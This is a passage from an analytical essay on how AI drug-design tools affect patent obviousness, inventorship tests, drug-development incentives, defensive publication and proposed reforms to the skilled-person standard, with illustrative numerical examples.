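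Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that, for the existing technologies, the tools generally gave enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce the invention, though with some errors. For the hypothetical technologies, none of the tools produced a workable solution. Their specifications looked credible but were wrong or speculative. Ouellette and colleagues thought that many of the specifications for both kinds of technology would still have satisfied a patent examiner.

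Training data seems to explain why the tools succeeded on existing technologies and failed on hypothetical ones. The tools had probably been trained on descriptions of the existing technologies, so their success there is weak evidence that they could have invented them. The hypothetical technologies were unsolved problems, much harder than what most patents cover, so the tools could have failed on them and still been useful to inventors. The study is small, and the tools are now old. Its most lasting lesson is that if a rival shows a court a fluent AI-written description of the chemist's invention, someone needs to check whether what it describes would work.

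For a molecule, that means making and testing it in a laboratory. Ouellette and colleagues also ran the tools themselves, so their study doesn't show what results an ordinary engineer would get with them.

A more direct experiment would have two groups of working chemists attempt the same problem, one with a general-purpose model and the other with only their usual tools. If many more chemists in the first group came up with molecules that worked, that would be good evidence of what the model adds to ordinary skill.

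### Test cases for the human contribution

Experiments might also help to settle who counts as an inventor. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, want companies, universities and others to create test cases on purpose instead of waiting for disputes to arise. The volunteers would

1. make a series of inventions with different amounts of human and AI involvement,
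2. file patent applications in several countries, each explaining exactly who or what did which part, and
3. appeal against any rejections, so that higher courts have to rule on them.

In the stricter version of the plan, the inventions all come from one field and range from 0% to 100% human contribution. If patent offices are consistent, they should reject everything below some level of human contribution and accept everything above it. With five evenly spaced cases, for example, they might reject those at 0% and 25% and accept the rest, which would put the threshold between 25% and 50%. A broader version covers more fields and more ways of using AI but is less precise.

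Shchetynin and colleagues haven't filed any of these applications, but in August 2024 they ran a pilot survey asking 23 intellectual property and AI specialists about six hypothetical cases. In one, a researcher asks ChatGPT for patent claims on a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible. 17% agreed that the researcher met the legal criteria for an inventor, and 69% disagreed. After the researcher asked for specific changes, such as a single frame with a folding fork, 30% agreed and 35% disagreed. In another case, a researcher used an AI simulation to improve an air disinfection device, choosing which settings to vary and over what ranges, and 65% agreed that the researcher met the criteria.

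With 23 respondents, each answer moves the result by about four percentage points, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the pattern suggests a problem with the plan. Respondents seemed to care about what kind of work the human did, and a scale from 0% to 100% has no obvious way to record that. The legal test for conception also depends on the kind of work. An engineer who spends a month tuning a model may contribute less to the idea than a colleague who supplies one crucial feature in a sentence.

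Obviousness could also interfere with the plan, which assumes that every test invention would otherwise deserve a patent. An examiner might well reject the folding bicycle as obvious and never consider who invented it. Shchetynin and colleagues describe a similar outcome for an application by Perritt, who in November 2024 asked ChatGPT to design an AI system for spotting patent infringement. He filed the result at the USPTO with a declaration explaining how he had used AI. The final rejection, in March 2025, cited obviousness and ineligible subject matter but did not object to Perritt as the inventor.

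### Using an experiment in court

If a model reproduced the chemist's molecule, a court would need to know how the model performs on other inventions to judge how strongly this suggests the molecule was obvious. For example, a model without hindsight might reproduce 60 of 100 obvious inventions and 10 of 100 non-obvious ones. If it then reproduced the chemist's molecule, and the odds had been even beforehand, the chance that her molecule was obvious would be 60 out of 70, or about 86%.

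A model with hindsight might reproduce 95 of the obvious inventions and 90 of the others. If it also reproduced her molecule, the chance that the molecule was obvious would rise only from 50% to 51%.

| Illustrative model | Obvious inventions reproduced | Non-obvious inventions reproduced | Chance of obviousness if it reproduces hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hindsight | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 86% |
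| With hindsight | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 51% |

A failure would also be informative, though less so than a success. If the model without hindsight didn't find her molecule, the chance that it was obvious would fall from 50% to about 31%. A patent owner could fairly cite that as evidence that the molecule wasn't obvious, but a rival could reply that the model was weak or the question was badly worded. Courts should expect each side to keep trying prompts until it gets the answer it wants, so they should ask to see all the runs.

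Assembling the 200 inventions would be harder than running the model, because somebody has to decide which ones were obvious, and real cases don't always provide a clear answer. Lunney and Johnson point out that the judges split two to two in each of the two lawsuits behind Mandel's experiments. A model calibrated on decisions like those would reproduce their disagreements and any hindsight bias in them.

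An experiment is easier to defend when it tests a more specific question, such as whether a particular tool, in the form available on the filing date, would have led its users to the claimed molecule. Such a test bears directly on the third thing a challenger would need to prove under *Kubin*, and it avoids the European appeal boards' concerns about later documents and loaded questions. The challenger would still need separate evidence that ordinary chemists used the tool. If the tool found the molecule in 30 of 100 runs, the court would also have to decide whether that was often enough, since more runs would only measure the rate more precisely.

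## Effects on the incentive to do research

Even if an experiment showed that any chemist with an AI model would have found a particular molecule, someone would still have to pay to turn it into a medicine. That often costs much more than finding the molecule, but the expense isn't part of the obviousness test. Companies might therefore leave useful drugs undeveloped if the test became stricter, though loosening it could reward them for work they would have done anyway.

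### Would the invention have come anyway?

In *Graham*, the US Supreme Court said patent law needed a way to pick out the inventions that nobody would devise or disclose "but for the inducement of a patent". *The Inducement Standard of Patentability* (Abramowicz and Duffy, 2011) argues that this idea should guide the whole law of obviousness. On this view, a patent is worth granting only when nobody would have made or developed the invention without it.

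The Court didn't say how soon the invention would have to appear. Few inventions would stay undiscovered forever, so Abramowicz and Duffy would sometimes allow a patent that only makes an invention appear sooner. Suppose a patent leads a company to launch a drug in 2030 instead of 2034 and keeps out copies until 2042. Patients get the drug four years sooner, but then for eight years they pay more than they would have without the patent. If AI would have led another company to launch the drug in 2031 without a patent, patients gain only one year and overpay for eleven.

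Courts have seldom applied this test directly. The Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2003 that it was right in theory but not "administrable", and a federal appeals court vacated an opinion by Judge Richard Posner that had relied on it. An examiner would have to estimate research costs, likely sales and rivals' plans, none of which applicants have to disclose. Abramowicz and Duffy think judges could still use the test if they defined the skilled person partly by economic incentives, much as they use economics to define the "reasonable person" in negligence cases. Even if judges never do, the test can help identify which patents AI makes unnecessary.

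### Cheap to find, expensive to test

The economist de Rassenfosse (2026) argues in *Patents after the Invention Machine* that the main problem is that AI makes candidate inventions very cheap to produce, which the debate about machine inventors misses. Patent holders may then receive windfalls for inventions that would have appeared without patents. He treats drugs and biotechnology as a harder case because turning an idea into a product remains expensive.

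Suppose a company is deciding whether to work on a gearbox or a drug, and AI cuts the cost of inventing either by 90%. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Project | Invention | Development | Total cost | Earnings if rivals can copy | Earnings with a patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, before AI | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Gearbox, with AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Drug, before AI | 100 | 500 | 600 | 100 | 900 |
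| Drug, with AI | 10 | 500 | 510 | 100 | 900 |

Before AI, the company would lose money on the gearbox without a patent. With AI, it would make $1 million even if rivals copied the design, so a patent would only raise its profit to $17 million at its customers' expense. The company would still need a patent on the drug. Even if AI found the molecule at no cost, the company would spend $500 million on development and, without a patent, earn back only $100 million.

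*Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, an economics paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), asks whether AI has removed the market failure that justifies patents or moved it to another stage of innovation. In this example, AI has removed the failure for the gearbox, while the drug's market failure was mostly in development to begin with. *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2024) similarly finds it unclear whether anyone needs the incentive of a patent to create AI-generated inventions, but sees a stronger case for patents as an incentive to bring them to market.

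The cost of developing a drug is known only roughly. The highest estimate Ni cites is about fourteen times the lowest, but even the lowest, $314 million, would be hard to recover if copies arrived immediately. Generic manufacturers can rely on the original company's trials, so they enter the market without paying for their own.

AI might also reduce trial spending per successful drug by identifying compounds that are more likely to succeed. According to Rai, about 90% of compounds that enter clinical trials have historically failed. If testing each one costs $50 million on average, a company spends $500 million on trials for every success. Doubling the success rate to 20% would cut that to $250 million, a far larger saving than eliminating the cost of discovery.

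Some early evidence suggests that AI could help with this. Rai describes an exploratory study in which scientists at AbbVie trained a model on laboratory safety data for more than a million compounds, then tested it on 857 molecules that companies had already tried in people. The model predicted over 70% of the known unintended effects. More than half of its predictions for discontinued drugs were new, and these could be hidden dangers or false alarms.

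### Drugs left on the shelf

A higher bar for patents would do the most harm if companies abandoned good drugs because they couldn't patent them. *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (Roin, 2009) argues that companies already do this. Roin found that they check a drug's patent position at least three times before clinical trials and frequently drop promising drugs with weak protection.

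Roin points out that the obviousness test can make the most promising drugs the hardest to patent, because a drug is more likely to be obvious if chemists had good reason to expect it to work. Better predictions make this problem worse. Suppose an ordinary model predicts that one molecule is very likely to treat a disease and that another is unlikely to. If the examiner assumes that chemists use the model, a company may find the second molecule easier to patent, and so have a reason to develop the drug that is less likely to help patients.

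The evidence shows that companies drop drugs for this reason, but not how much the public loses. Rai describes the evidence as qualitative and based partly on interviews, and Roin says nobody can know how many of the abandoned drugs would have proved valuable. If companies shelved 100 drugs that were ready for trials, a 90% failure rate suggests that about ten would have reached patients. Companies may also have spent the money they saved on other drugs that turned out just as well.

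A company can sometimes redesign an old compound to make it patentable. In slides for a talk, Roin (2019) objects that the redesign adds cost. AI could make it much cheaper, but if any chemist could do the redesign with the same model, an examiner might find the new version obvious.

Patent life also influences which drugs companies choose to develop. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before human trials. They can get an extension equal to half the time spent in trials plus all the time spent in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, up to a maximum of five years.

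| | 7 years of trials | 13 years of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patent life left at approval | 9 years | 3 years |
| Extension | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| Protection after approval | 13.5 years | 8 years |

Without the cap, the company with the longer trials would get a 7.5-year extension. Roin calls the policy "dumb" because drugs that take longer to develop usually cost more and so need more protection.

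In a 2015 study of cancer trials, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams combined a theoretical model with original data. As Rai summarizes it, they found that companies favored treatments for late-stage cancer over early treatment and prevention, where trials take longer and use up more of the patent term. Companies also prefer short trials because they earn back their investment sooner, so patent life may explain only part of the pattern. Still, the study is better evidence than interviews that the details of patent law affect which drugs companies test.

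AI could lengthen this protection by speeding up the work between filing and human trials, so that less of the patent's life is used up. It could also shorten the protection by leading companies to file on molecules they have barely studied.

### Paying whoever files first

A patent system can also reward a company that files early over one that does more research. Suppose one company files for a patent as soon as its AI model generates a molecule, while another spends a year testing whether the same molecule works in animals. The first company gets the patent, and the second may have to buy a license or abandon the project. Rai expects AI to encourage such races to file, because it generates ideas almost instantly and can also draft the applications.

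US law does little to stop this. An invention needs a credible use, but Rai explains that in practice this requirement mostly rules out inventions such as perpetual motion machines. Applicants can also describe experiments they haven't done. IPKat counters that patent offices do require some evidence for the particular invention, although far less than drug regulators do. A company could still meet that standard long before anyone knew whether its drug was safe.

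AI could make it much less expensive to patent molecules speculatively. Suppose each application costs $20,000 to file, and 1 in 500 of the molecules a speculator claims eventually matters to someone's drug. If designing each molecule takes $50,000 of a chemist's time, the speculator spends $35 million for every patent that matters. If AI does the design for almost nothing, that falls to about $10 million. A company about to spend $500 million on trials might well pay more than that for a license. Filing costs would then be the main limit on speculation.

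Early patents have advantages. Rai cites a 2020 study by Joan Farre-Mensa and colleagues, which found that winning a patent improved startups' access to venture capital. The law professor John Duffy has argued that if companies are going to race for a patent anyway, one benefit of an earlier race is that the patent expires sooner. That benefit is doubtful for a drug, since a patent that expires too soon may leave nobody willing to pay for clinical trials.

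Poor early research is also expensive. Rai cites a 2015 estimate of up to $28 billion a year spent on preclinical research that other scientists can't reproduce. She doesn't blame this mainly on patents, and says the FDA is primarily responsible for making sure companies do enough testing before trials. But a company that has raced to file must then hurry into trials while its patent term runs down.

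A stricter obviousness standard could intensify the race to file early. If the skilled person's tools improve every few months, a molecule may become obvious while a company waits for test results, even if no rival finds it. Schallop (2026) argues in *When the Quantum-AI Invention Stack Speeds Up Discovery* that patent work has to move to an earlier stage of research. This is sensible advice for any one company, but if every company follows it, patent offices will receive more claims to molecules that nobody has tested.

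### When a machine publishes the molecule first

Companies don't need to file patents to block others. They can simply publish. For a document to show that the chemist's molecule isn't new, it must

1. have been publicly accessible before her filing date,
2. disclose that particular molecule, and
3. enable a skilled person to make it.

Publishing a molecule's structure can block a later patent on it, even if the publisher never made the molecule or gave a use for it. Rai explains that a structure in a long list can be enough, and that US law presumes a skilled person could make what a document describes. A chemist who wants to patent the molecule would have to prove otherwise, and she must also give a use for it. In 2024, the USPTO asked the public whether documents that AI wrote and no human reviewed should get the same presumption.

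Publishing random molecules would block few later patents. Rai cites estimates that there are at least 10^33 possible drug-like molecules, so a random list of 100 million would have about a 1 in 10^25 chance of including any particular one.

A targeted list is much more dangerous. In the earlier example, each suggestion from the chemist's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being her molecule, so twenty suggestions would almost certainly miss it. But if a rival published 50,000 suggestions without testing any, the chance that the list included her molecule would be 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%.

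The rival would also give up its own chance to patent those molecules, so it would need another reason to publish, such as protecting a product it already sells. Companies can do similar damage by accident. Roin describes how they file very broad applications and later drop most of the compounds, which remain in the published text as prior art. AI makes it easy to write much longer applications.

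The requirement that a document enable the skilled person to make the molecule offers some protection, because many structures a model proposes may be hard to synthesize. However, a skilled person with AI that plans syntheses could make more of them, so raising the level of ordinary skill would turn more machine-written lists into effective prior art.

Ouellette and colleagues warn, according to Stanford Law School, that AI will lead patent offices to refuse more patents because of earlier AI-written documents that don't really disclose the invention. Examiners work under tight time limits, so they may not check whether a document does.

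A chemist who loses the patent on a molecule could still seek one on using it to treat a disease. But that second patent may not be enough for a company to fund trials. According to Rai, companies decide whether to begin clinical development mainly based on how strong they expect the patent on the molecule to be and how long they expect it to last.

### Secrecy, exclusivity and private data

If patents become harder to get, companies may keep more inventions secret. De Rassenfosse points out in *AI-Generated Inventions*, a slide presentation for WIPO, that rivals can often work out how a product is made despite the secrecy, and that secrecy makes technology harder to sell or license and means other researchers learn less.

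Secrecy is a poor way to protect a conventional drug, since a rival can buy the pills and identify the molecule. It works much better for the AI model that designed the drug, the model's training data and the records of failed experiments. *Why AI is changing the patent rules*, a trade report on a panel of life-science patent experts, says AI is making companies rethink the choice between patents and trade secrets. Many drug companies will probably patent the molecule and keep the model secret.

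Lawyers are already giving similar advice. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) advises companies to leave out details of models and data that are not needed to make and use the compound, because they only help competitors. It also warns that "the model said so" teaches a reader nothing, and recommends explaining the scientific reasoning behind a molecule. If companies follow this advice, examiners may learn more about why a molecule should work but little about the tools that ordinary chemists use. Rai found that drug patents already contained almost nothing about AI.

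When the FDA approves a new small-molecule drug, generic manufacturers can't rely on the company's trial data for five years. The company gets this protection even if the molecule was obvious or no human invented it. It is weaker than a patent because a rival can still run its own trials, but few would want to pay for them just to sell the same drug.

Five years is often too short. Suppose the drug in the earlier example earns its $900 million at a steady $75 million a year over 12 years, about the middle of the ten to fourteen years of protection that Roin says drugs get on average. Five years of exclusivity would bring in $375 million. With the $100 million it could earn in competition with copies, the company would take in $475 million, still less than the $510 million cost. But if AI also halved the cost of development to $250 million, five years would be more than enough, and the company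 wouldn't need a patent.

Roin thinks existing exclusivity periods are rarely long enough and wanted Congress to lengthen them. Rai sees a larger role for such exclusivity later, if reliable science no longer requires human input but safety trials remain expensive.

Companies with private data have an advantage under any of these arrangements. They can use that data to avoid some expensive failures and to find better molecules, which, as Ni argues, may also be easier to patent. A startup couldn't easily repeat the AbbVie study without safety data on a million compounds. If patents reveal less about research methods, newcomers will have even fewer ways to catch up.

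### What economic models predict

Several recent papers use mathematical models to predict how AI will affect innovation. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci model companies that choose between projects combining similar ideas and projects combining distant ones, which fail more often but pay more when they succeed. A successful company has a monopoly until a rival replaces its product with a better one.

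AI makes combinations of distant ideas more likely to succeed, but it also helps rivals. If a better drug comes along every ten years on average, a successful company can expect a ten-year monopoly, but only a five-year one if AI doubles the pace. A patent may not help much, because a rival with a better drug can take the market without copying anything.

Bazzichi and colleagues define the power of AI in research as m^φ × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1 − κ), where m is the AI's productivity, α is the share of research tasks it does, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. For a given productivity, AI is most powerful when α equals κ. If κ is 0.6, raising the AI's share from 60% to 90% reduces its power by about 27%. At 100%, its power is zero, and companies pursue only the most incremental research.

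The paper gives two reasons for this decline. AI works best in fields with plenty of data, so it may draw researchers toward well-explored topics, and companies with similar tools may duplicate each other's work. Both concerns are reasonable, but the collapse at full automation follows directly from the (1 − α) term in the formula. That term is an assumption about how much research depends on people, and nobody has tested it on fully automated research.

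Two 2025 models by Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarize, are more optimistic about highly capable AI. In one, modest AI encourages incremental research by filling gaps between known results, while more powerful AI encourages exploration. In the other, AI helps people apply research. Scientists ignore it when it is weak, limit their ambitions to match its abilities when it is moderately capable, and take on more novel work only once it is advanced. Disagreement among these models is a good reason not to base patent policy on any one of them.

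Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, study a different rule, the requirement for human input. In their model, a company chooses between AI and human workers, and protection depends on an imperfect signal of how much human work it used. If protection is worth $5 million and using more people raises the chance of getting it from 20% to 90%, the company would pay up to $3.5 million extra for those people, even if AI could do the work equally well. If AI saves more than that, the company will use AI and accept a lower chance of protection. Depending on how much AI saves, the rule can therefore eliminate the use of AI, or the system of protection can break down.

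In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, every successful company gets a monopoly, and in the model by Döttling and colleagues, protection depends on human input, so neither model covers the effects of a higher bar for obviousness.

Bazzichi and colleagues cite research from 2021 and 2024 suggesting that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs and for companies with enough expertise to filter out false positives. Freilich and Rai's 2025 study measured what companies report in their patents, not what they spend on research. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether companies have cut or redirected research because AI makes patents less certain.

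### Who is giving the warnings

The trade press has been more alarmed than the data justifies. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, Quinn (2026) warns that AI could "weaken the economic foundation" of drug discovery. Gene Quinn founded IPWatchdog, which published the article and sells courses, conferences and sponsorships to the patent profession. That business benefits from threats to patents, although this doesn't make the warning wrong.

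In the podcast episode *AI and Drug Patents*, Quinn (2026) discussed "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyze a published invention and file patents on related drugs. This is plausible because a patent application discloses which protein to target and what kind of molecule works, and an AI model could generate variations within days. If the original applicant's claims are narrow, some of those variations will fall outside them.

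A stricter obviousness standard could protect a pioneering drug company from fast followers. The pioneer's published application is prior art against anyone who files afterwards. If any chemist with an AI model could produce the follower's molecule after reading that application, the follower's patent should fail for obviousness. The follower could still sell its drug, but it would have to pay for trials with no patent to keep out generic copies. Drug companies that worry about fast followers therefore have a reason to want examiners to count AI among the skilled person's tools. The Intellectual Property Owners Association wanted to restrict that practice in 2024. But patients may benefit from followers, since similar drugs compete on price.

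*Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that investors should treat uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk and include it in the price. In its drug example, the company expects $900 million if its patent survives and $100 million if it doesn't. Without AI, the project costs $600 million and is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the patent is below 37.5%. AI cuts the cost to $510 million, which raises that limit to almost 49%. Cheaper discovery therefore offsets some of the legal uncertainty that AI creates.

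Some writers in the trade press are less worried. In *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, also on IPWatchdog, Akopyan (2026) accepts some of the warnings but says most misidentify what went wrong, and blames "bad channels and bad judgment" instead. Sisvel's *AI invention's patent paradox* says that once AI is a standard research tool, the skilled person must eventually be assumed to have it too. Sisvel makes its money by licensing patents, so its support for a higher patentability bar is somewhat surprising, but it may have less to lose than it seems because courts would still judge its existing patents by the tools available when they were filed.

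Vertinsky (2025), in *Reorienting patent policy towards responsible AI design*, argues that the largest technology companies have heavily influenced the policy debate, and that the debate has focused too narrowly on private incentives to innovate. Her criticism also applies to drug companies' warnings that they wouldn't develop drugs without patents. Such a warning may be true, but it doesn't show that the public needs to grant a patent on every molecule a company's model suggests.

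## Proposals for changing the standard

Some lawyers would leave the obviousness test unchanged and let it accommodate AI, while others would replace it for drugs. Ni sorts the proposals into three groups: those that keep the present test, those that redefine the skilled person, and those that rely on something else. His own proposal and Rai's go further and would change what a patent rewards.

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. Suppose the chemist's protein is a well-known drug target, and many chemists in her field use models like hers. She synthesized twenty of the compounds the model suggested, and one of them, whose structure nobody had published, blocks the protein.

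### Treat AI as a question of fact

Connor Romm, whose article Ni discusses, thinks the present test is adequate. Courts would look at the tools a skilled person had access to and assume the person had "the good sense" to use them. Maurice Schellekens, another writer in Ni's first group, expects the bar to rise automatically as better AI becomes a normal tool. AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, holds a similar view. Its *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions* describes the skilled person as a hypothetical human who uses AI only if that is "expected from the average person in the field".

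To reject the chemist's application under this approach, an examiner has to show that ordinary chemists used such models when she filed, and that a model would have led them to her molecule. Dated papers or sales records could prove the first point. The second is harder to prove, because another chemist with the same model would probably have found a different binder. The applicant would probably get a patent on her molecule, but not on every molecule that blocks the protein.

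Ni objects that nobody has explained how to measure what a skilled person with AI can do. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because courts rarely need an exact measurement. If there is too little evidence about the models, whoever has to prove obviousness loses. In court that is the challenger, who must bring clear and convincing evidence, as Rai notes. The approach is therefore workable, but it favors patent owners whenever companies keep their models secret.

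Perritt suggests that the patent office could take official notice of the leading general-purpose AI tools, which means accepting without further proof that skilled people have them. That seems reasonable for chatbots that anyone can open on a phone, but it wouldn't work for a specialized drug-design model. Even for a chatbot, official notice would establish only that chemists had the tool, not that the tool could find the claimed molecule.

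Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Regina Jin would instead assume that the ordinary AI is an uncreative model already disclosed in the prior art. The chemist would almost certainly get her patent, because the law would assume that her colleagues lack the tools they actually use. Ni thinks this assumption conflicts with *KSR*, under which the skilled person has ordinary creativity, and he is probably right.

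### Make applicants disclose their use of AI

Kenny Truong, also in Ni's first group, would require applicants to disclose their use of AI, so that examiners could learn what is normal in a field. Kahwaji supports a similar duty in Europe and the UK. She argues that without it, an examiner may mistake a model's routine output for an ingenious idea.

One disclosure wouldn't help an examiner much in assessing the chemist's molecule, since it would show only that one chemist used the model. But if applicants named models like hers in 300 of the 400 applications filed in her field in one year, an examiner would have dated evidence that such models were common, at least among people who apply for patents.

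Truong argues that the USPTO can already ask applicants about AI's role in an invention, because its rules let examiners request information reasonably necessary to decide whether the invention is patentable. The office has been reluctant to use that power widely. In May 2024, then-director Kathi Vidal said the office wasn't adding a requirement to disclose AI use, and predicted that AI's role would become harder to identify as AI became ubiquitous.

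Companies have a more practical reason to resist. Ni explains that if information about a model matters to patentability, the patent office makes it public when it grants the patent. Some applicants can't agree to that because they use another company's model under a contract that forbids disclosure. Ni gives the example of an agreement between Bayer and the AI drug company Exscientia.

Kahwaji accepts that disclosure could make inventors lose their competitive edge and require them to keep detailed records, but she argues that one standard for everyone would reduce the disadvantage. She points to labeling and documentation rules in the EU's AI Act that patent law could adopt. A short statement of which model the applicant used, when, and for what task would avoid most of the confidentiality problem. Such statements would be enough to measure how common a tool is, but not to test what it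 can do.

The chemist would still worry that an examiner would use her statement against her, as the Federal Circuit did with Kubin and Goodwin's reference to a cloning manual. Tabrez Ebrahim would therefore make disclosure voluntary and reward it with faster examination and lower fees. Applicants would accept this more easily, but those with the most routine inventions would have the strongest reason not to disclose.

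### Keep old models for examiners to query

Haque and colleagues would give examiners a way to test obviousness themselves. Because examiners typically study an application two or three years after the inventor files it, the USPTO could

1. keep its own dated models that approximate what industry had,
2. store old versions of the commercial models, or
3. ask Congress to make developers keep them.

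An examiner would act as a curious skilled person and give a few simple prompts to the model as it stood on the filing date. If the model's answers pointed away from the invention, that could count in the applicant's favor.

In the chemist's case, the examiner would load the version of the AI from her filing date and ask it for molecules that block her protein. It would probably suggest structures other than hers, so her molecule would count as non-obvious. Haque and colleagues even say that an invention should be non-obvious "by definition" if an examiner can't easily replicate it with AI from the time.

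That goes too far. A working chemist might run the model for a week, test its suggestions and feed the results back, while an examiner has only a few hours and no laboratory. An examiner might therefore fail only because they didn't try very hard. A success could also mislead, because the examiner has read the application and may put a hint in the prompt. Haque and colleagues recognize the risk of hindsight bias and suggest checking whether similar prompts also work. Having an examiner who has never seen the application write the prompts would be a better safeguard.

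Even so, the archive itself is a good idea. Without one, the two sides in a lawsuit ten years from now will argue about a model that nobody can run. Getting copies of specialized commercial models would be the hard part, and no archive could include the private data that companies use with them.

The USPTO already uses AI to search for prior art. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) describes a pilot program, launched in October 2025, that sends applicants AI-generated search results before examination begins. But finding documents does not show what a chemist could have designed with them.

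### Change who the skilled person is

Ni's second group has four proposals for redefining the skilled person. The mildest comes from Dan Traficonte and Ben Armstrong, who would replace the person with a team and eventually give the team AI. The change would matter if finding the chemist's molecule meant retuning a model, which a computer scientist on the team could do but an ordinary chemist couldn't. Ni expects little practical difference, since courts already allow the skilled person to have knowledge from several fields. He also notes that real teams communicate badly, and a court would have trouble estimating how badly.

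Abbott would go much further and replace the skilled person with a machine. Ni objects that fully automated inventing machines are still a distant prospect, though that may not be true for long. Ni also objects that someone would have to choose the reference machine and its data, but the same problem arises if the standard is a human chemist who uses a model.

Kahwaji makes a more fundamental case for keeping the skilled person human. She sees a patent as part of a social contract in which society rewards people for creating and sharing knowledge. She fears that a machine standard would marginalize human inventors. She also thinks legal concepts can adapt to technology without being discarded, as presumed consent did when people began shopping online.

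A human-centered test could reward people for work their software did. Kahwaji avoids this by giving the human skilled person AI tools, including sophisticated ones that aren't open to everyone, and she welcomes a higher bar for patents. Including exclusive tools is hard to reconcile with European practice. The European Patent Office normally expects common general knowledge to be widespread in a field. A single patent or journal article usually isn't enough, so a model that only one company has would fall well short.

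Abbott himself accepts that the chemist's molecule would be about as obvious to a human using an inventing machine as to the machine alone. Choosing between the two standards would therefore affect people's views of what patents are for more than it would affect who gets one, at least until machines do research that no ordinary human could direct. This favors keeping a human as the skilled person, because a machine standard would require a new statute and change few results.

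Patric Reinbold's "person having ordinary skill in AI" would change results. A court would ask

1. whether a skilled person would have started with the same algorithm and data as the inventor,
2. whether the prior art and training data would have motivated that person to modify the algorithm to reach the invention, and
3. whether that person would reasonably have expected success.

The chemist used a common model without modifying it, so her answer to the first question would weaken her case, and she would have little evidence to offer on the second. A colleague who found the same molecule with an unusual model might get a patent. This is hard to reconcile with § 103, which concerns the invention, not how it was made.

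Reinbold's defenders could cite *In re Hoeksema* (1968), where an American court said that a compound may not be obvious if the prior art offers no obvious way of making it. But that reasoning covers only the difficulty of making a compound. A molecule that took an ingenious search to find may still be easy to make once a chemist knows its structure.

Olga Gurgula proposes assuming that the skilled person has the best AI available, rather than ordinary tools. She relies on an English case about a Genentech patent on t-PA, a protein that dissolves blood clots, in which the court gave its hypothetical team "the best available equipment". Her approach would avoid having to work out what an average model could do. But a model that is best for one protein may be poor for another, and a judge would have to identify the best one years later.

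This would be the harshest test for the chemist. She could lose her patent because of a model that neither she nor most of her colleagues had used. Ni cites Dornis's objection that the proposal would also penalize the owner of the best model, whose own results would automatically look obvious. In the US, the proposal conflicts with the word "ordinary" in § 103.

### Look for other signs of invention

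Courts could give more weight to secondary considerations instead of imagining a skilled person with AI. Daniele Fabris considers long-felt need very promising, since juries readily accept that patients need better drugs and don't have to understand how a model works. If other chemists had spent fifteen years trying and failing to block the protein, the chemist's success would seem less obvious.

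AI weakens that evidence. Lemley has pointed out that a sudden outside change, such as AI, can let everyone solve a problem that no one could solve before. Failures that predate the chemist's model would then prove little. Later failures would be better evidence, but they might not go back far enough. In *Adapt Pharma v. Teva*, the Federal Circuit was not persuaded by a need that had begun three years before the patent's priority date. If useful new models keep appearing every year or so, few needs will go unmet long enough with the same tools to count.

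Unexpected results are more promising. Ni recommends looking for an unexpected kind of property, because the Federal Circuit finds this more persuasive than a greater degree of an expected one. In *In re May* (1978), for example, a drug's unexpected lack of addictiveness supported a patent even though its effectiveness was predictable. The chemist would have a much stronger case if her molecule had an unforeseen benefit like this.

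The strategy has limits. In *Vanda v. Teva* (2023), the Federal Circuit held an invention obvious despite unexpected results, because a skilled person would reasonably have expected success. Ni also expects the strategy to become less effective as models learn to predict and improve several properties at once.

Haque and colleagues would count the quality of a model's training data as a new kind of evidence, because a model trained on specialized private data might produce something that common models wouldn't. But courts want secondary evidence to relate to the features of the claimed invention, and a well-prepared dataset isn't a feature of a molecule. Ni adds that rewarding private data would encourage companies to hoard it. The proposal also wouldn't help the chemist, who used a common model.

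#### Finding the problem

Yuan Hao would reward the person who finds a problem that nobody knew about, even if AI solves it. The proposal fits how some people work with AI, and it has support in older law. In *In re Sponnoble* (1969), an American court said that an invention may lie in discovering the source of a problem, even if the remedy is obvious once the source is known.

Recent decisions are less encouraging. In *ImmunoGen v. Stewart* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that a solution can be obvious even if the inventor's particular problem was unknown, because a skilled person might have reached it for another reason. AI could give skilled people more such reasons, and it can also find problems.

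Ni's version is narrower and stronger. It bases the argument for a patent on the discovery of a new biological target for a drug, so a challenger would have to show that a skilled person could have found both the target and the molecule. The chemist can't use this argument because her protein was already well known. If she had been the first to show that it causes the disease, she would probably get her patent, unless a skilled person could also have used public models to identify the protein.

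#### Running the invention again

Abbott's most concrete proposal is a regeneration test. As Ni describes it, a court would choose a standard machine and see whether it could independently reproduce the invention without undue experimentation. Perritt adds that Abbott would run several machines in parallel to make the result more reliable.

The test replaces a judge's guess with something observable, but someone has to decide how many attempts to allow. In the earlier example, twenty suggestions would almost never include the chemist's molecule, while 50,000 almost certainly would. A court would probably uphold her patent if it allowed as many suggestions as a normal research project would test in the laboratory, but she would probably lose if it counted everything a computer could generate overnight.

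The machine's training data must also contain no trace of her invention. Ni raises the opposite problem, that a machine trained only on public data may fail to reproduce something that was routine for companies with private data. A machine's failure to reproduce a drug company's molecule would therefore be weak evidence that the molecule was inventive.

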